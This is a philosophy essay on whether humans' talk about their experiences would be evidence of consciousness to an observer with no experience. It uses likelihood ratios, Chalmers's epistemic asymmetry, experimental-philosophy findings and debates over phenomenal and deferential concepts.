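# Are human reports of consciousness evidence for an observer that has no experience?

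## The question and the ideas it rests on

People often talk about their inner lives. They complain of headaches, wonder whether a friend sees the same blue that they do, and write books about why a brain should feel anything at all. Listeners seldom treat this talk as evidence that humans have experiences, because they have experiences themselves and assume that other people do too. One problem in the philosophy of mind concerns an observer that can watch, calculate and weigh hypotheses but feels nothing, and that is encountering humans for the first time. The problem is whether hearing and reading what humans say about their experiences should make this observer more confident that they have them.

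Several philosophers have imagined such a reasoner. *Unconscious aliens* (Pruss 2024) describes highly intelligent aliens that have beliefs, concepts and motives but no consciousness. Pruss defends the idea's coherence by pointing out that humans keep their beliefs even when totally unconscious. *Conversations with Zombies* (Moody 1994) describes philosophers without experience who wonder whether human talk about consciousness is evidence of anything. Chalmers (1996) poses the problem most sharply, in a passage of about a page in *The Conscious Mind*, where he considers what someone who knew all of physics but had never had an experience would believe.

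### What the observer is asking about

"Consciousness" has several meanings, and the observer's question is hard for only one of them. Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What is it like to be a bat?* supplied the usual formula for this meaning, which is that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, or experience. For example, there is something it is like to bite into a lemon, but presumably nothing it is like to be a doorstop.

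The word "conscious" also has functional senses, which concern what a system can do. Chalmers's examples include being awake, being able to introspect, being able to report one's internal states, paying attention and acting deliberately. An observer without experience could establish all of these about humans by ordinary investigation. If "conscious" meant "able to report one's own internal states", accurate reports would settle the matter, since giving such a report demonstrates the ability. Confusing a functional sense with the experiential one therefore makes the evidence look conclusive when it is not. Chalmers groups the functional senses as "awareness", roughly a state in which a system has access to information and can use it to control its behaviour. He thinks that awareness accompanies experience wherever experience occurs, but he learned of that link partly from his own case. The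 outside observer has abundant evidence of awareness in humans but no experience of its own from which to learn of the link.

Philosophers use zombies to distinguish the two senses. A zombie is a hypothetical being physically and behaviourally the same as a human but with no experience. Chalmers describes a zombie twin, identical to him molecule for molecule, that looks at the trees outside the window, eats chocolate and can describe what is going on inside it, but feels nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry, few people, if any, think zombies actually exist. The usual dispute is about whether they are conceivable or possible, and what would follow for physicalism, the view that consciousness involves only physical processes. For the outside observer, zombies are one detailed way in which humans might turn out to lack experience. They would produce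 every word of the human literature on consciousness. In 1931 G. F. Stout described a world of zombies in which human bodies would still write books, speak in Parliament and argue about materialism, and he found the idea incredible to common sense. Part of the dispute is whether an observer with no experience should share that reaction.

### Evidence and the likelihood ratio

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more. For evidence $E$ and hypothesis $H$ it is

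$$\frac{\Pr(E \mid H)}{\Pr(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

and a reasoner who learns $E$ multiplies the odds on $H$ by this number.

Suppose a hotel has a fire on one night in a hundred. Its alarm sounds on 95% of the nights with a fire and, because of steam, on 5% of the nights without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.05, or 19, so the alarm raises the odds of a fire from 1:99 to 19:99. The alarm is good evidence of a fire, even though the probability of one is still only about 16%.

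Suppose instead that a wiring fault sets off the alarm every night at three. The alarm is then certain to sound whether or not there is a fire, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the guest should stay at 1%. Evidence of this kind is evidentially neutral. A louder alarm would still be neutral, and an observer likewise can't conclude that consciousness talk is informative just because there is a lot of it. A ratio below 1 lowers the probability. For example, if the guest opens the door and smells no smoke, a fire becomes less likely.

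In the observer's case, $H$ is the hypothesis that humans are conscious and $E$ is their talk about consciousness. The top of the fraction may be high, since we would expect conscious creatures with language to talk about their experiences. But the ratio also depends on how probable the same talk would be from creatures that had no experience, and most of the philosophical difficulty is in estimating that probability.

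### Chalmers's epistemic asymmetry

Chalmers's passage comes from a chapter on whether physical facts can explain consciousness, and is the third of his five arguments that they can't. He calls it the argument from epistemic asymmetry, and credits Keith Gunderson with describing a similar "investigational asymmetry" between first-person and third-person claims in 1970.

Chalmers holds that people get their belief in consciousness from having experiences. He then supposes that someone knows every detail of physics, down to the position and history of each particle and field. This person could in principle work out the higher-level facts, including how organisms function, how humans behave and which brain mechanisms produce the behaviour. But if they had never had an experience, nothing in that causal account would lead them to believe that experience exists, and the idea would seem unreasonable,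 "almost mystical".

Chalmers allows that human reports might provide "indirect evidence" of consciousness, since one could learn from the physical facts that many organisms claim to be conscious and to have mysterious subjective experiences. But he adds that this evidence would be "quite inconclusive", and that the most natural conclusion might be the eliminativist one, that there is no experience in these creatures, "just a lot of talk".

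Chalmers's argument relies heavily on comparing consciousness with other phenomena. Philosophers worry about other minds, meaning how anyone knows that other people have experiences, but nobody worries about other lives or other economies. Someone who knows all the physical facts about an organism and its surroundings can tell whether it is alive. Memory is a slightly harder case, because people may find it easier to detect in themselves than in others. Chalmers replies that detecting it in others only takes more work, but he thinks no amount of outside investigation could establish that someone is conscious. He concludes that consciousness does not *logically supervene* on the physical, which means that the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience by logic and meaning alone.

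Functionalists hold that having a mental state means having the right causal relations among inputs, internal states and behaviour. If they are right about experience, and if reflection on the concept is enough to show it, then an observer with complete physical knowledge could deduce that humans are conscious even without their testimony. Chalmers replies that a functional definition of experience changes the subject, because it explains how people come to make reports but leaves out the experience that goes with them.

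Even if Chalmers is right in that exchange, his conclusion implies little about the likelihood ratio. He needs only the claim that physical facts don't *entail* consciousness, and evidence can be very strong without entailing what it supports. Fingerprints on a safe, for example, are evidence that their owner robbed it, but they don't entail it. A reader could fully accept the asymmetry argument and still think human reports are excellent evidence, or think they are worthless. Chalmers makes the remark about "a lot of talk" in passing, while arguing for something else, and attaches no probabilities to it.

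Chalmers gives a reason to expect that the observer would be hard to convince. He writes that consciousness could "go the way of the vital spirit" if people had no direct knowledge of it. Vitalists believed in a special life force because they doubted that physical mechanisms could account for reproduction, adaptive behaviour and other functions of living things. Biochemistry explained how the mechanisms perform these functions, which left nothing for the force to explain. Chalmers thinks humans can't dismiss experience in the same way, because for them it is one of the things that need explaining. For the outside observer, experience is only a hypothesis, and it is justified only if it helps explain something the observer can see.

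### Neutral, weakly positive or negative

The reports might be neutral (a ratio of exactly 1), weakly positive (somewhat above 1) or negative (below 1). If they are negative, a reasonable observer would think human consciousness less likely after hearing them. Chalmers's few sentences could be quoted in support of any of these views.

Chalmers's wording best fits the weakly positive verdict. "Inconclusive" evidence is still evidence, whereas the alarm with the wiring fault is irrelevant to whether there is a fire. His wording also softens during the passage. He first says that the grounds for belief in consciousness come "solely" from one's own experience, but a page later he says they come "primarily" from one's own case, with external evidence playing "at best a secondary role". A secondary role would still give external evidence some weight, though "at best" allows that it may have none.

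An observer can reach the eliminativist conclusion even if the reports are evidence for consciousness. The conclusion depends on the probability the observer ends with, while the likelihood ratio measures how far and in which direction the reports move that probability. Suppose the observer starts by giving human consciousness a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is about right for something almost mystical, and judges the talk five times as probable if humans are conscious as if they are not. It ends at about 1 in 200, so it still believes that humans have no experience, even though the reports have raised the probability nearly fivefold. A negative verdict, that the reports are evidence against consciousness, would require some reason to think such talk *more* probable from creatures without experience. For example, the observer might expect creatures with real experiences to describe them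 in a settled, unpuzzled way, and so take the bafflement as a sign that something else is going on. Chalmers offers no reason of this sort.

The gap between neutral and weakly positive can seem too small to bother with. But weak evidence accumulates if its pieces are independent of one another: fifty observations with a ratio of 1.1 each multiply to more than 100. Fifty neutral ones multiply to 1. (Human reports are far from independent, since people learn from each other how to talk about their minds, so nobody should simply multiply them.)

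Pruss argues that some human reports would give his aliens evidence for a related hypothesis, dualism, the view that consciousness is non-physical. He doesn't think a special human vocabulary for experience would be evidence for it, because the aliens should expect humans to process some inputs differently. But he thinks many humans' conviction that their experiences lack physical properties should give the aliens "some evidence". If someone describes an object of perception as colourless, that is a reason to think it has no colour, and Pruss treats introspection the same way. The aliens would then have to account for the humans who report no such conviction, and work out which group introspects better. They start with the thought that humans have some "special mode" of representing the world, so an observer that doubts whether there is any experience at all would need to be convinced of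 more.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model for comparing the evidence for consciousness in artificial systems and animals. It assesses humans as if they were a newly discovered species about which investigators knew only some 200 indicators, and it leaves out what humans know by introspection. The indicators cover much more than what people say, and range from being carbon-based to having representations of oneself. Starting from a probability of 1/6, chosen largely for illustration, the model arrived at 0.85 for humans. This raises the odds from 1:5 to about 28:5, a likelihood ratio of roughly 28. Chickens, which report nothing, received a ratio of 4.6, so in this model a creature can score fairly well without making any reports.

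It would be a mistake for the outside observer to adopt the figure of 28. The model averages over 13 theories and informal perspectives on consciousness, each of which specifies how strongly a given feature indicates experience. Shiller and colleagues note that most such theories were originally developed to describe consciousness in humans. The people who developed them assumed that humans are conscious and asked what goes with consciousness. An observer with no experience can read the theories, but it would need grounds for trusting them that don't include the premise that humans are conscious.

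### Two kinds of observer

How much the observer knows makes a large difference. One kind of observer has only human behaviour and texts, such as libraries and recorded conversations, and doesn't know what goes on inside the creatures that produced them. For this observer, zombies in the strict sense are only one of many ways in which humans might lack experience. Nagel mentions robots or automata that "behaved like people though they experienced nothing", and these could have any sort of internal machinery. The observer has to spread its probability over all these possibilities and consider how likely each would be to produce this particular literature. Its estimate can change a good deal when it learns something about the machinery.

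The other kind of observer, the one Chalmers has in mind, knows every physical fact about humans and can already deduce every sentence they will utter. The physical facts *screen off* the talk, meaning that once the observer knows them, the talk gives it no further information about anything. In that sense, the reports are trivially neutral for this observer, whichever theory of consciousness is true. It can usefully ask instead whether the physical facts taken together, including the brain processes that lead to the talk, are more likely if humans are conscious. Because it knows the physical facts, it can doubt that humans have experience only by supposing that they are zombies in the strict sense.

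For both observers, the answer depends on a few assumptions about consciousness and about the observer itself. One is whether experience affects what people say. Epiphenomenalists deny that it does, because they hold that the brain produces experience but experience has no physical effects. Another is how probable the observer finds the various possible psychophysical laws, which state which physical or functional states come with which experiences. Much also depends on how easily creatures without experience could come to talk about experience as humans do, whether by imitation or because their brains misrepresent their own workings. The observer also has to understand, at least roughly, what "experience" means before it can give any probability to the hypothesis that humans have it.

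## Human reports as data and as testimony

An observer that collects what humans say about their inner lives will mostly find short remarks about particular moments. People say they felt the pinprick, that the soup is burning their tongue, or that their knee has started hurting again. Less often they make general claims, for example that they are conscious, or that there is more going on in them than in a thermostat. Some people say that consciousness is baffling, that no amount of brain science could explain it, or that someone else's red might look like their green.

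Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, calls everything people say about consciousness "phenomenal reports", including simple statements like "I am feeling pain now". In problem reports, people express a sense that consciousness poses a special problem, and Chalmers sorts the thoughts behind these reports into four main classes. Some are about explanation, such as the thought that there is a gap between brain processes and experience. Others are about what consciousness is, such as the thought that it is non-physical or a basic feature of the world. Some are about knowledge, such as the thought that it is hard to know what it is like to be a bat, and others are about possibility, such as the ideas of zombies and of people whose colour experiences are swapped.

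The observer should weigh these kinds of talk separately, because they aren't equally surprising. Any talking creature that can detect damage to its body has a use for "I felt that pinprick", so that report is likely whether or not the creature feels anything. A general claim to be conscious is also easy to explain if the speaker means being awake and able to respond. Problem reports are harder to explain, because they don't warn anyone of anything and it isn't obvious why a creature would insist that its damage detector is more than physical. They are therefore the most promising evidence of experience, unless something other than experience leads brains to produce them. The observer would also want to know how many humans say such things without having read philosophy.

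### How common each kind is

Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, reviews research on how ordinary people think about experience. In a collection of about a billion words of American English, "consciousness" occurs 21,011 times, compared with 36,471 for "anger" and 34,712 for "joy". Roughly 13,000 of the uses of "consciousness" come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and in many others the writer just means being awake. Children hardly use the word. In a database of conversations between young people and their carers, children said "hurt" 4,348 times, "angry" 718 times and "itch" 43 times. Reuter found only one use of "conscious", by a nine-year-old reading a story.

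In *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, Sytsma and Fischer tested whether people ordinarily use "experience" for mental states, as philosophers often suppose. They classified 600 uses of "experience" and "experiences", drawn equally from non-academic sources, academic writing in general and philosophy journals. In the non-academic sources, the word nearly always meant knowledge and skill ("twenty years of experience") or a public event, such as a birth or a trip through a pyramid. Only in the philosophy of mind did most writers use it for mental states.

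People could still have the concept without a word for it. Sytsma and Machery (2009) tested for this indirectly in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*. Philosophers count both seeing red and feeling pain as phenomenally conscious states, so someone who shares their concept should either attribute both to a simple robot or deny it both. Participants read about Jimmy, a robot with a camera, wheels and grasping arms, which either picked out objects by colour or avoided something that would hurt a human. They then rated whether Jimmy saw red or felt pain, from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). People without philosophical training tended to agree that it saw red (a mean of 5.15) and deny that it felt pain (2.54). Philosophers tended to deny that it saw red as well (3.48). Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people don't have the philosophers' concept.

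Critics replied that "saw red" can simply mean "detected red". Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, asked whether the robot "experienced" red and got much the same answers. When Fiala, Arico and Nichols gave people a list of statements that included both "detected green" and "saw green", only 7 of 25 participants said that the robot saw green. But Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, points out that only 57% of their participants said that a normal human saw green, so something about the list probably discouraged that answer. In a replication with 90 participants, 42% said that the robot saw the colour, and slightly more than half did after Sytsma made the statements more uniform. An effect that depends this much on wording is weak evidence about which concepts people have. Chalmers (2020), in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, also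 answers that most of the relevant words have several meanings, so people may have the concept even if no word expresses only that concept.

The way people ordinarily talk about pain gives the observer another reason for caution. Reuter and Sytsma asked people about a soldier who is badly injured in battle but feels nothing until the fighting is over. Philosophers usually hold that a pain must be felt to exist, but 70.2% of participants said the soldier had a pain and didn't feel it. Later studies suggest that people's views of pain vary with the context. But if "pain" often refers to something wrong with the body, "I have a pain in my leg" may be a report about the leg, which the observer can check by examining it.

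In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz investigated that question in four online studies. In the first, 58 participants read that every pain involves activity in a certain brain region and that every sample of water is made of H2O. They then rated, from 1 to 6, whether the brain activity fully explains pain and whether the feeling of pain "is just" that activity, and did the same for water and H2O. If people sense a hard problem, they should resist these claims about pain. However, 81% agreed that brain activity fully explains pain and 79% that the feeling is just brain activity, and the mean ratings for pain and water didn't differ significantly. In the second study, some of the 64 participants read less of the science or none. Overall, 81% agreed with the first claim about pain and 77% with the second, although this time people accepted the reduction of water more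 readily than that of pain.

In the third study, Díaz tried to provoke the puzzlement. The 60 participants read that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that the relation between them is controversial. Only 47% now agreed that brain activity explains pain, and 57% that pain is just brain activity. Among those who denied that pain is just brain activity, fifteen said that pain is something more, and fifteen said that the science is incomplete. A few said both, and the people classifying the answers often disagreed about which kind of answer they were reading. Of the 119 participants in the last study, 41% scored above the midpoint on a combined measure of problem intuitions and 48% scored below it. Those who thought well of the science in the story were less inclined to see a problem. A reflective or inward-looking temperament made no significant difference.

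Díaz concludes that few people see a hard problem, and that those who do are reacting to poor science. The second conclusion is shakier than the first. Someone who thinks that pain can't be brain activity may well rate research poorly if it seems to imply that it is. Díaz tried to rule this out with a three-item questionnaire about things like being in touch with one's emotions, which is a rough measure of how well someone knows their own experience. Díaz also tested only pain.

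Other findings suggest more puzzlement. Gottlieb and Lombrozo, in a study that Chalmers and Díaz both discuss, found that people think phenomena involving subjective experience are relatively hard for science to explain, though most still expected science to manage it. Sytsma and Snater asked people to imagine an exact physical duplicate of themselves. Participants gave middling ratings when asked whether the duplicate would feel pain when injured (4.25 out of 7) or dream when asleep (3.98), but Reuter notes that nobody asked whether it would have the same physical features, so some participants may have doubted that the copy was exact. Chalmers thinks that most people, or at least most reflective people in today's West, are inclined to make problem reports. Irvine, in a commentary on Chalmers, argues that the opposite possibility deserves equal attention, and that some people may have no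 such intuitions. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, found that ordinary people have a notion of the felt qualities of experience but think of those qualities as physical.

Most of this research used English speakers. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes looked at other languages in *"—", yishi, duh, um in zavest*. The dash in her title stands for the word missing from ancient Greek, which had no general equivalent of either "mind" or "consciousness". In Chinese the nearest word to "consciousness" is *yishi*, whose two parts both relate to knowing. One modern use of it covers nearly everything psychological, including will and personality, while another covers only mental activity that depends on language, and so excludes the feelings of animals. Croatian has a good word for "consciousness", but its speakers disagree about how to translate "mind". English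 itself had no noun "consciousness" until 1678. Wierzbicka (2019), in *From ‘Consciousness’ to ‘I Think, I Feel, I Know’*, adds that "consciousness" and "experience" are untranslatable English words, and wants researchers to stop relying on them.

Wilkes grants that the linguistic facts prove nothing, since every language lacks some words that others have, and scientists often need terms for things that ordinary speakers never noticed. But people who put consciousness at the centre of psychology usually say that it is obvious, more like a tiger than an electron, and it would be strange for whole cultures to have no word for something so obvious. The Greeks did talk about particular experiences. Aristotle wrote about pain, emotion and dreams, and Euripides had Medea speak at length about her feelings. But the Greeks had no general word for what those states have in common.

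The observer will therefore find many reports of particular experiences. But much of the puzzlement about consciousness will appear in books by people who had read one another, or in answers to questions that invited it.

### When many reports count as one

Suppose five people each make a report that is three times as probable if humans are conscious as if they aren't. If the reports are independent, the observer multiplies the ratios and gets 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243. If four of the five are repeating what the first one said, the combined ratio is only 3. Once the observer has heard the first report, it should expect the copies whether or not humans are conscious, so each copy has a ratio of 1.

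Philosophical writing about consciousness contains a lot of copying. Thousands of people have discussed what it is like to be a bat because Nagel did, so a survey of their essays would mainly measure Nagel's influence. But copying can't explain why people who have never been in contact all complain of pain. If the people on two isolated islands both report pain, their reports seem to be independent testimony.

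But the islanders have the same kind of brain. If that kind of brain makes people talk about experience even when they have none, the second island would have agreed with the first anyway. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the design of the human brain makes every culture talk about experience with probability 0.9 if humans are conscious and 0.1 if they aren't. If the design has no such effect, each culture still has a 0.2 chance of inventing such talk independently. The probability of finding the talk in one culture is then 0.92 if humans are conscious and 0.28 if they aren't, a ratio of about 3.3.

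The correct ratio for five cultures is about 9. Treating the cultures as independent would give more than 380. The probability that all five invented this way of talking separately is only about 1 in 3,000, so if all five talk this way, the reason is almost certainly their shared design. That design favors consciousness by only 0.9 to 0.1, so the ratio would stay at about 9 even with a hundred more cultures.

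Evidence from separate cultures helps the observer rule out a local fashion, but it can't show why human brains produce talk of consciousness. Speakers whose brains had a different origin would help more with that question than any number of extra humans. Chalmers suggests that people's reports about the mind come from a mixture of near-universal factors, such as ways of introspecting that most humans share, and variable ones, such as language and theory. He cites some cross-cultural evidence that people don't simply learn dualism from their culture, although that evidence is about whether a self could move to another body, not about experience as such. The more the shared factors matter, the closer all human reports come to being the testimony of a single witness, like a thousand complaints of pain from one person.

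### What consciousness scientists take for granted

Consciousness researchers rely on reports all the time, which may seem to show that the reports are trustworthy. In one common experiment, a researcher flashes an image and follows it with another that masks it, so that participants see the first image on some trials and miss it on others. The participants say whether they saw it, and the researcher looks for differences in brain activity between the two kinds of trial.

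*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2021) describes experiments like this in general terms. The researcher's measurements give a dataset $o$, which includes brain recordings and whatever the participant says or does. The researcher uses a theory of consciousness to predict an experience, $\mathrm{pred}(o)$, from the brain recordings, and also infers an experience, $\mathrm{inf}(o)$, usually from the participant's report. If the two don't match, the theory is wrong. For example, the researcher may predict from brain activity that the participant is seeing a cat, and the participant may report seeing a dog. Nobody observes the experience itself. Some experimenters use involuntary eye movements instead of reports, but they first had to learn from reports which movements go with which experiences.

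Kleiner and Hoel argue that two systems can give exactly the same reports while working very differently inside. If theorists base their predictions on the inner workings, they can predict different experiences for the two systems even though experimenters infer the same experiences from the reports, so at least one prediction must come out false. But no experiment could count against a theory whose predictions depend strictly on the reports. Both problems arise because experimenters have to assume how reports relate to experience before they can test a theory.

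Chalmers states that assumption openly in *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?* (2004). Researchers assume that other people have experiences and that their reports mostly reflect them. They can't test this directly, and Chalmers compares it with the physicist's assumption that there is an external world and that perception is a guide to it. Alvin Goldman, in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* (1997), asks whether introspective reports can be independently validated. A manufacturer can check a thermometer against other instruments. To check introspection this way, a scientist would need some other sign of experience, and scientists accept the available signs, such as patterns of brain activity, because they match what people report. Goldman gives up the demand that every scientific method have public, independent validation, rather than concluding that scientists should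 stop using reports. That is reasonable for someone who is already sure that people are conscious, but the outside observer has no such reason to drop the demand, because it is still trying to find out whether there is any experience for the reports to be right about.

Disputes over whether self-reports are evidence often confuse the hypothesis that a person consciously saw something with the hypothesis that the person is conscious at all. Some people point out that self-reports are evidence in the Bayesian sense, since you should be more confident that a woman was conscious of a flash if she says so than if she doesn't. Others reply that a zombie would say the same thing. Both claims are true. Suppose that participants report 90% of the flashes they consciously see and 3% of those they don't. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 30, which makes it very useful for deciding which flashes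 a conscious person saw. But both percentages assume that the participants are conscious. The outside observer also has to consider that none of them has ever experienced anything, and in that case they could report exactly the same flashes (and certainly would if they were zombies in the strict sense). The ratio of 30 therefore doesn't help the observer decide whether the participants are conscious.

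The success of consciousness science doesn't settle whether human reports of consciousness are evidence for an observer that has no experience. Such an observer could run the same experiments and publish the same results about which brain activity goes with which reports. Where human researchers had written "consciously seen", it could write "reported as seen", and its predictions would be just as good.

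### Testimony about something the hearer has never met

People accept many things they can't check, because someone has told them. They usually ask whether the speaker is honest and in a position to know. The outside observer could ask the same about humans, who are talking about something it has never come across.

John Locke discusses a hearer in a similar position in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). The Dutch ambassador told the King of Siam that water in Holland sometimes became so hard in cold weather that people walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's other strange stories, but "now I am sure you lie". David Hume used a similar example in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), in which an Indian prince refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly"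 and naturally needed very strong testimony to be persuaded. But he added that frost wasn't contrary to the prince's experience. The prince had seen water only in a warm climate, so he had little evidence of how it behaves in a Russian winter.

Hume's remark applies to the observer too. The observer has never had an experience, but it has never been a human either, so its own case is poor evidence that humans lack experience. Its doubt is harder to resolve than the king's, though. The king suspected the ambassador of lying, and he could have checked by questioning other travellers who had had no chance to agree on a story, or by sending someone to Holland in January. The observer has little reason to think that humans are lying. It worries that they are all sincerely mistaken in the same way and for the same reason, which more human witnesses can't rule out, and it has no way to check directly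 as the king did.

A woman blind from birth can do better than the king without leaving home. She can put a wooden letter on a shelf across the room, ask a sighted stranger to name it, then repeat the test with a new letter and a new stranger. A guess would be right 1 time in 26, and three correct guesses in a row would happen 1 time in 17,576. She can therefore soon be confident that sighted people pick up shapes at a distance, even if she has no idea what seeing is like.

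The observer can run this test too, and humans will pass. But it can explain their success by tracing the light from the letter to the eye and the signals from the eye to the mouth. "I felt that pinprick" passes in the same way, since it fits the pin, the nerve signals and the withdrawn hand. The blind woman's test shows only that sighted people can detect shapes. If she also credits them with visual *experiences*, she is drawing on what she knows from hearing and touch, where detecting things comes with experience, and the observer has no such sense to draw on.

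The observer might argue from humans' track record. They turn out to be right about the letter, the pin and thousands of other things, so perhaps it should trust them about experience, the one thing it can't check. The argument is good if the same ability lies behind both kinds of statement. People trust an accountant's new figures when her earlier ones have always been correct, but her skill with figures is no reason to accept her views on the afterlife. The observer doesn't yet know whether humans' skill at detecting pins gives them any authority about experience.

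Moody compares beings without experience to ordinary people listening to mystics, who report states that they sometimes call superconsciousness. Outsiders can repeat a mystic's words without really knowing what the words mean. Mystics say that their states are beyond description, yet they seem to understand one another. Moody imagines that a few zombies (in his looser sense, beings that behave very much, but not exactly, like humans) discover a discipline that makes them conscious after long practice. They would struggle to persuade the others to take it up, and the others could easily dismiss it as marginal or pathological. Moody concludes that people shouldn't reject mystical reports just because the states are so unfamiliar. William James had taken a similar position in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), where he said that mystical states have authority over those who have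 them but that outsiders have no duty to accept them uncritically.

The observer has better evidence than a mystic's listeners in one respect. Mystics are rare, and a sceptic can look for whatever is unusual about them, such as long fasts. Nearly all humans report pains and colours, so the observer can't attribute those reports to a few abnormal people. But the observer is worse off in another respect. When a mystic says that she has been in the presence of something infinite, most listeners accept that she had an extraordinary experience, because they have experiences themselves, and doubt only that there was anything beyond it. The observer has no experiences, so it has to doubt that she had one at all.

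Even so, the mystics are the closest match of the three. The king could have checked the ambassador's story by going to look at the ice, and the blind woman can check what the sighted say by feeling the letter. But if humans have experiences, it is hard to name anything the observer should expect to find that it couldn't already predict from how their brains work. The best candidate is people's talk about experience, which might never have arisen without experience, but that depends on whether experience influences what people say.

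The prince also had an advantage that the observer may lack. He had never seen ice, but he knew what water was and had touched hard things, so he could understand what the travellers told him.

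## Whether the observer can understand the claim

The outside observer may have heard thousands of humans say that they are conscious and still not know what they mean. It can't use a likelihood ratio to weigh these reports unless it can consider the hypothesis that humans are conscious, as distinct from the hypothesis that they are awake or that their brains work in a certain way.

Humans seem to understand the word "conscious" through acquaintance with their own experiences, but the observer has no experiences. It could instead defer to humans and mean whatever competent speakers mean by the word. Or it could use "consciousness" as a name for whatever makes humans talk about consciousness.

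### Concepts that require experience

Many philosophers think that people have special concepts for their own experiences, known as phenomenal concepts, which nobody can get from a book. The idea is an old one. Locke thought that nobody could form the idea of a scent they had never smelt, and Hume wrote that a blind man "can form no notion of colours". Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, states the modern version precisely in order to attack it. A concept of a type of experience is phenomenal only if, under normal circumstances, a human being can possess it only after having an experience of that type. (The words "under normal circumstances" allow for oddities, such as a surgeon who implants the concept.)

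On one theory, these concepts work like quotation marks. When someone thinks about how a toothache feels, the thought contains a sample of the feeling, much as a sentence about a word can contain the word. If that is right, a being that has never felt anything cannot form such a thought, because it has no feeling to include in it.

Most of this debate is about people who lack one kind of experience. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, a scientist called Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something when she leaves and sees a red rose. But Mary has seen grey and felt hungry, so even in the room she can at least think of seeing red as something of the same general kind. The outside observer has no experiences of its own to use as examples.

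Ball distinguishes being unable to *know* something from being unable even to *think* it, and illustrates the difference with Martine Nida-Rümelin's story of Marianna. Like Mary, Marianna has grown up in a colourless room, but she then enters one with unlabelled splashes of paint on the walls. She can look at a splash and wonder whether this is what it is like to see red, though she doesn't have enough information to answer. Mary can't even ask that question, because she has no experience of colour to attend to.

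If the concept of consciousness requires experience, the observer is like Mary and lacks the concept, so it would be a mistake to call the reports neutral for it. Reports are neutral for an observer if it assigns a probability to human consciousness and keeps the same probability after hearing them. An observer without the concept has no such probability before or after. The reports don't change its opinion, but that isn't enough to make them neutral, since they don't change a stone's opinion either. In practice, an observer that finds the reports neutral can look for better evidence, whereas one without the concept wouldn't recognise better evidence if it had some.

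Chalmers imagines an expert in physics who has never had an experience, and he assumes that this expert can understand the claim that humans are conscious well enough to reject it. But Moody thinks that scientists without experience wouldn't grasp what there was to explain.

An observer without the concept could still consider the *sentence* "Humans are conscious". Alter's *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument* discusses a similar example from Anthony Brueckner, in which a trustworthy set theorist tells him that a technical sentence is true. Brueckner can believe that the sentence is true without knowing which truth it expresses. The observer could likewise assign a probability that "Humans are conscious" is true. But it would not know what would make the sentence true, so it could hardly estimate how humans would talk if the sentence were true.

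### Borrowing the concept from humans

On some theories of meaning, a person in Brueckner's position can do better than that, because people can have concepts that they barely understand. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell a beech from an elm, yet he could believe that there were elms in the park. Tyler Burge described a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. When his doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, the man accepts that he was wrong and doesn't protest that he meant a different disease, so he seems to have had the doctor's concept all along. He has it because he lets other speakers' usage determine what his word applies to. Philosophers call a concept deferential if people can have it in this way.

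Ball argues that concepts of experience are deferential too. While still in her room, Mary can agree with people outside that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet. After she leaves, she can truly say "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know", and it is hard to see how that could be true if she lacked the concept while she was wondering. Ball also points out that some philosophers deny that experiences exist, and they must have the concept, or they wouldn't be disagreeing with anyone. Michael Tye, who had earlier defended phenomenal concepts, made nearly the same case against them in *Consciousness Revisited* (2009). If Ball and Tye are right, the observer could pick up the word "conscious" from conversations and books and mean by it what humans mean.

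Alter replies that possessing a concept differs from mastering it. In his example, Joe has heard that water is H2O but couldn't explain what a molecule is, while Josie is an expert chemist. Perhaps both know that water is H2O, but only Josie has mastered the concepts. Mary may possess the concept of seeing red in her room, but she masters it only when she sees the rose. Tye objects that Mary would then discover nothing when she sees it. If he says on trust that a tree is an elm, and says it again years later as the world's leading authority on elms, he is stating the same fact he knew before. Alter answers with Nagel's story of an ancient Greek philosopher who hears from a reliable source that matter is energy. If the philosopher learns the physics years later, it seems natural to say that he has discovered something, even though he already knew the sentence was true. Ball has since responded,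 in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, that no appeal to mastery could save phenomenal concepts.

The observer can have a hypothesis without mastering the concepts in it. Joe can be 95% confident that water is H2O, and can become more confident when a second chemist agrees with the first. But it is difficult to work out a likelihood ratio without mastery. Suppose Putnam finds a leaf with a lopsided base under a tree. The leaf is good evidence that the tree is an elm and not a beech, but Putnam doesn't know what elm leaves look like, so he has to ask a botanist. Similarly, the observer has to judge how creatures with experiences would talk, and the only experts it could ask are the humans whose reports it is trying to assess.

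A lack of mastery might also explain why an observer with complete physical knowledge can't deduce that humans are conscious. Alter notes that someone who has merely heard of prime numbers couldn't work out that there are infinitely many of them, however well they reasoned. Their failure wouldn't show that there is no proof. Likewise, the facts about experience might follow from the physical facts even if an observer with only a borrowed concept of experience can't deduce them. Drawing on Chalmers, Alter answers that mastery doesn't seem to be enough. Even after Mary has seen colours, she wouldn't automatically be able to tell from a complete physical description of a bat or a Martian whether it has experiences of that sort.

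Deference also raises a problem for the observer that Mary doesn't face. She gets her concept from people who have seen red, whereas the observer would get its concept from humans without knowing whether any of them has ever felt anything. If no human has, everyone is deferring to speakers who haven't mastered the concept either.

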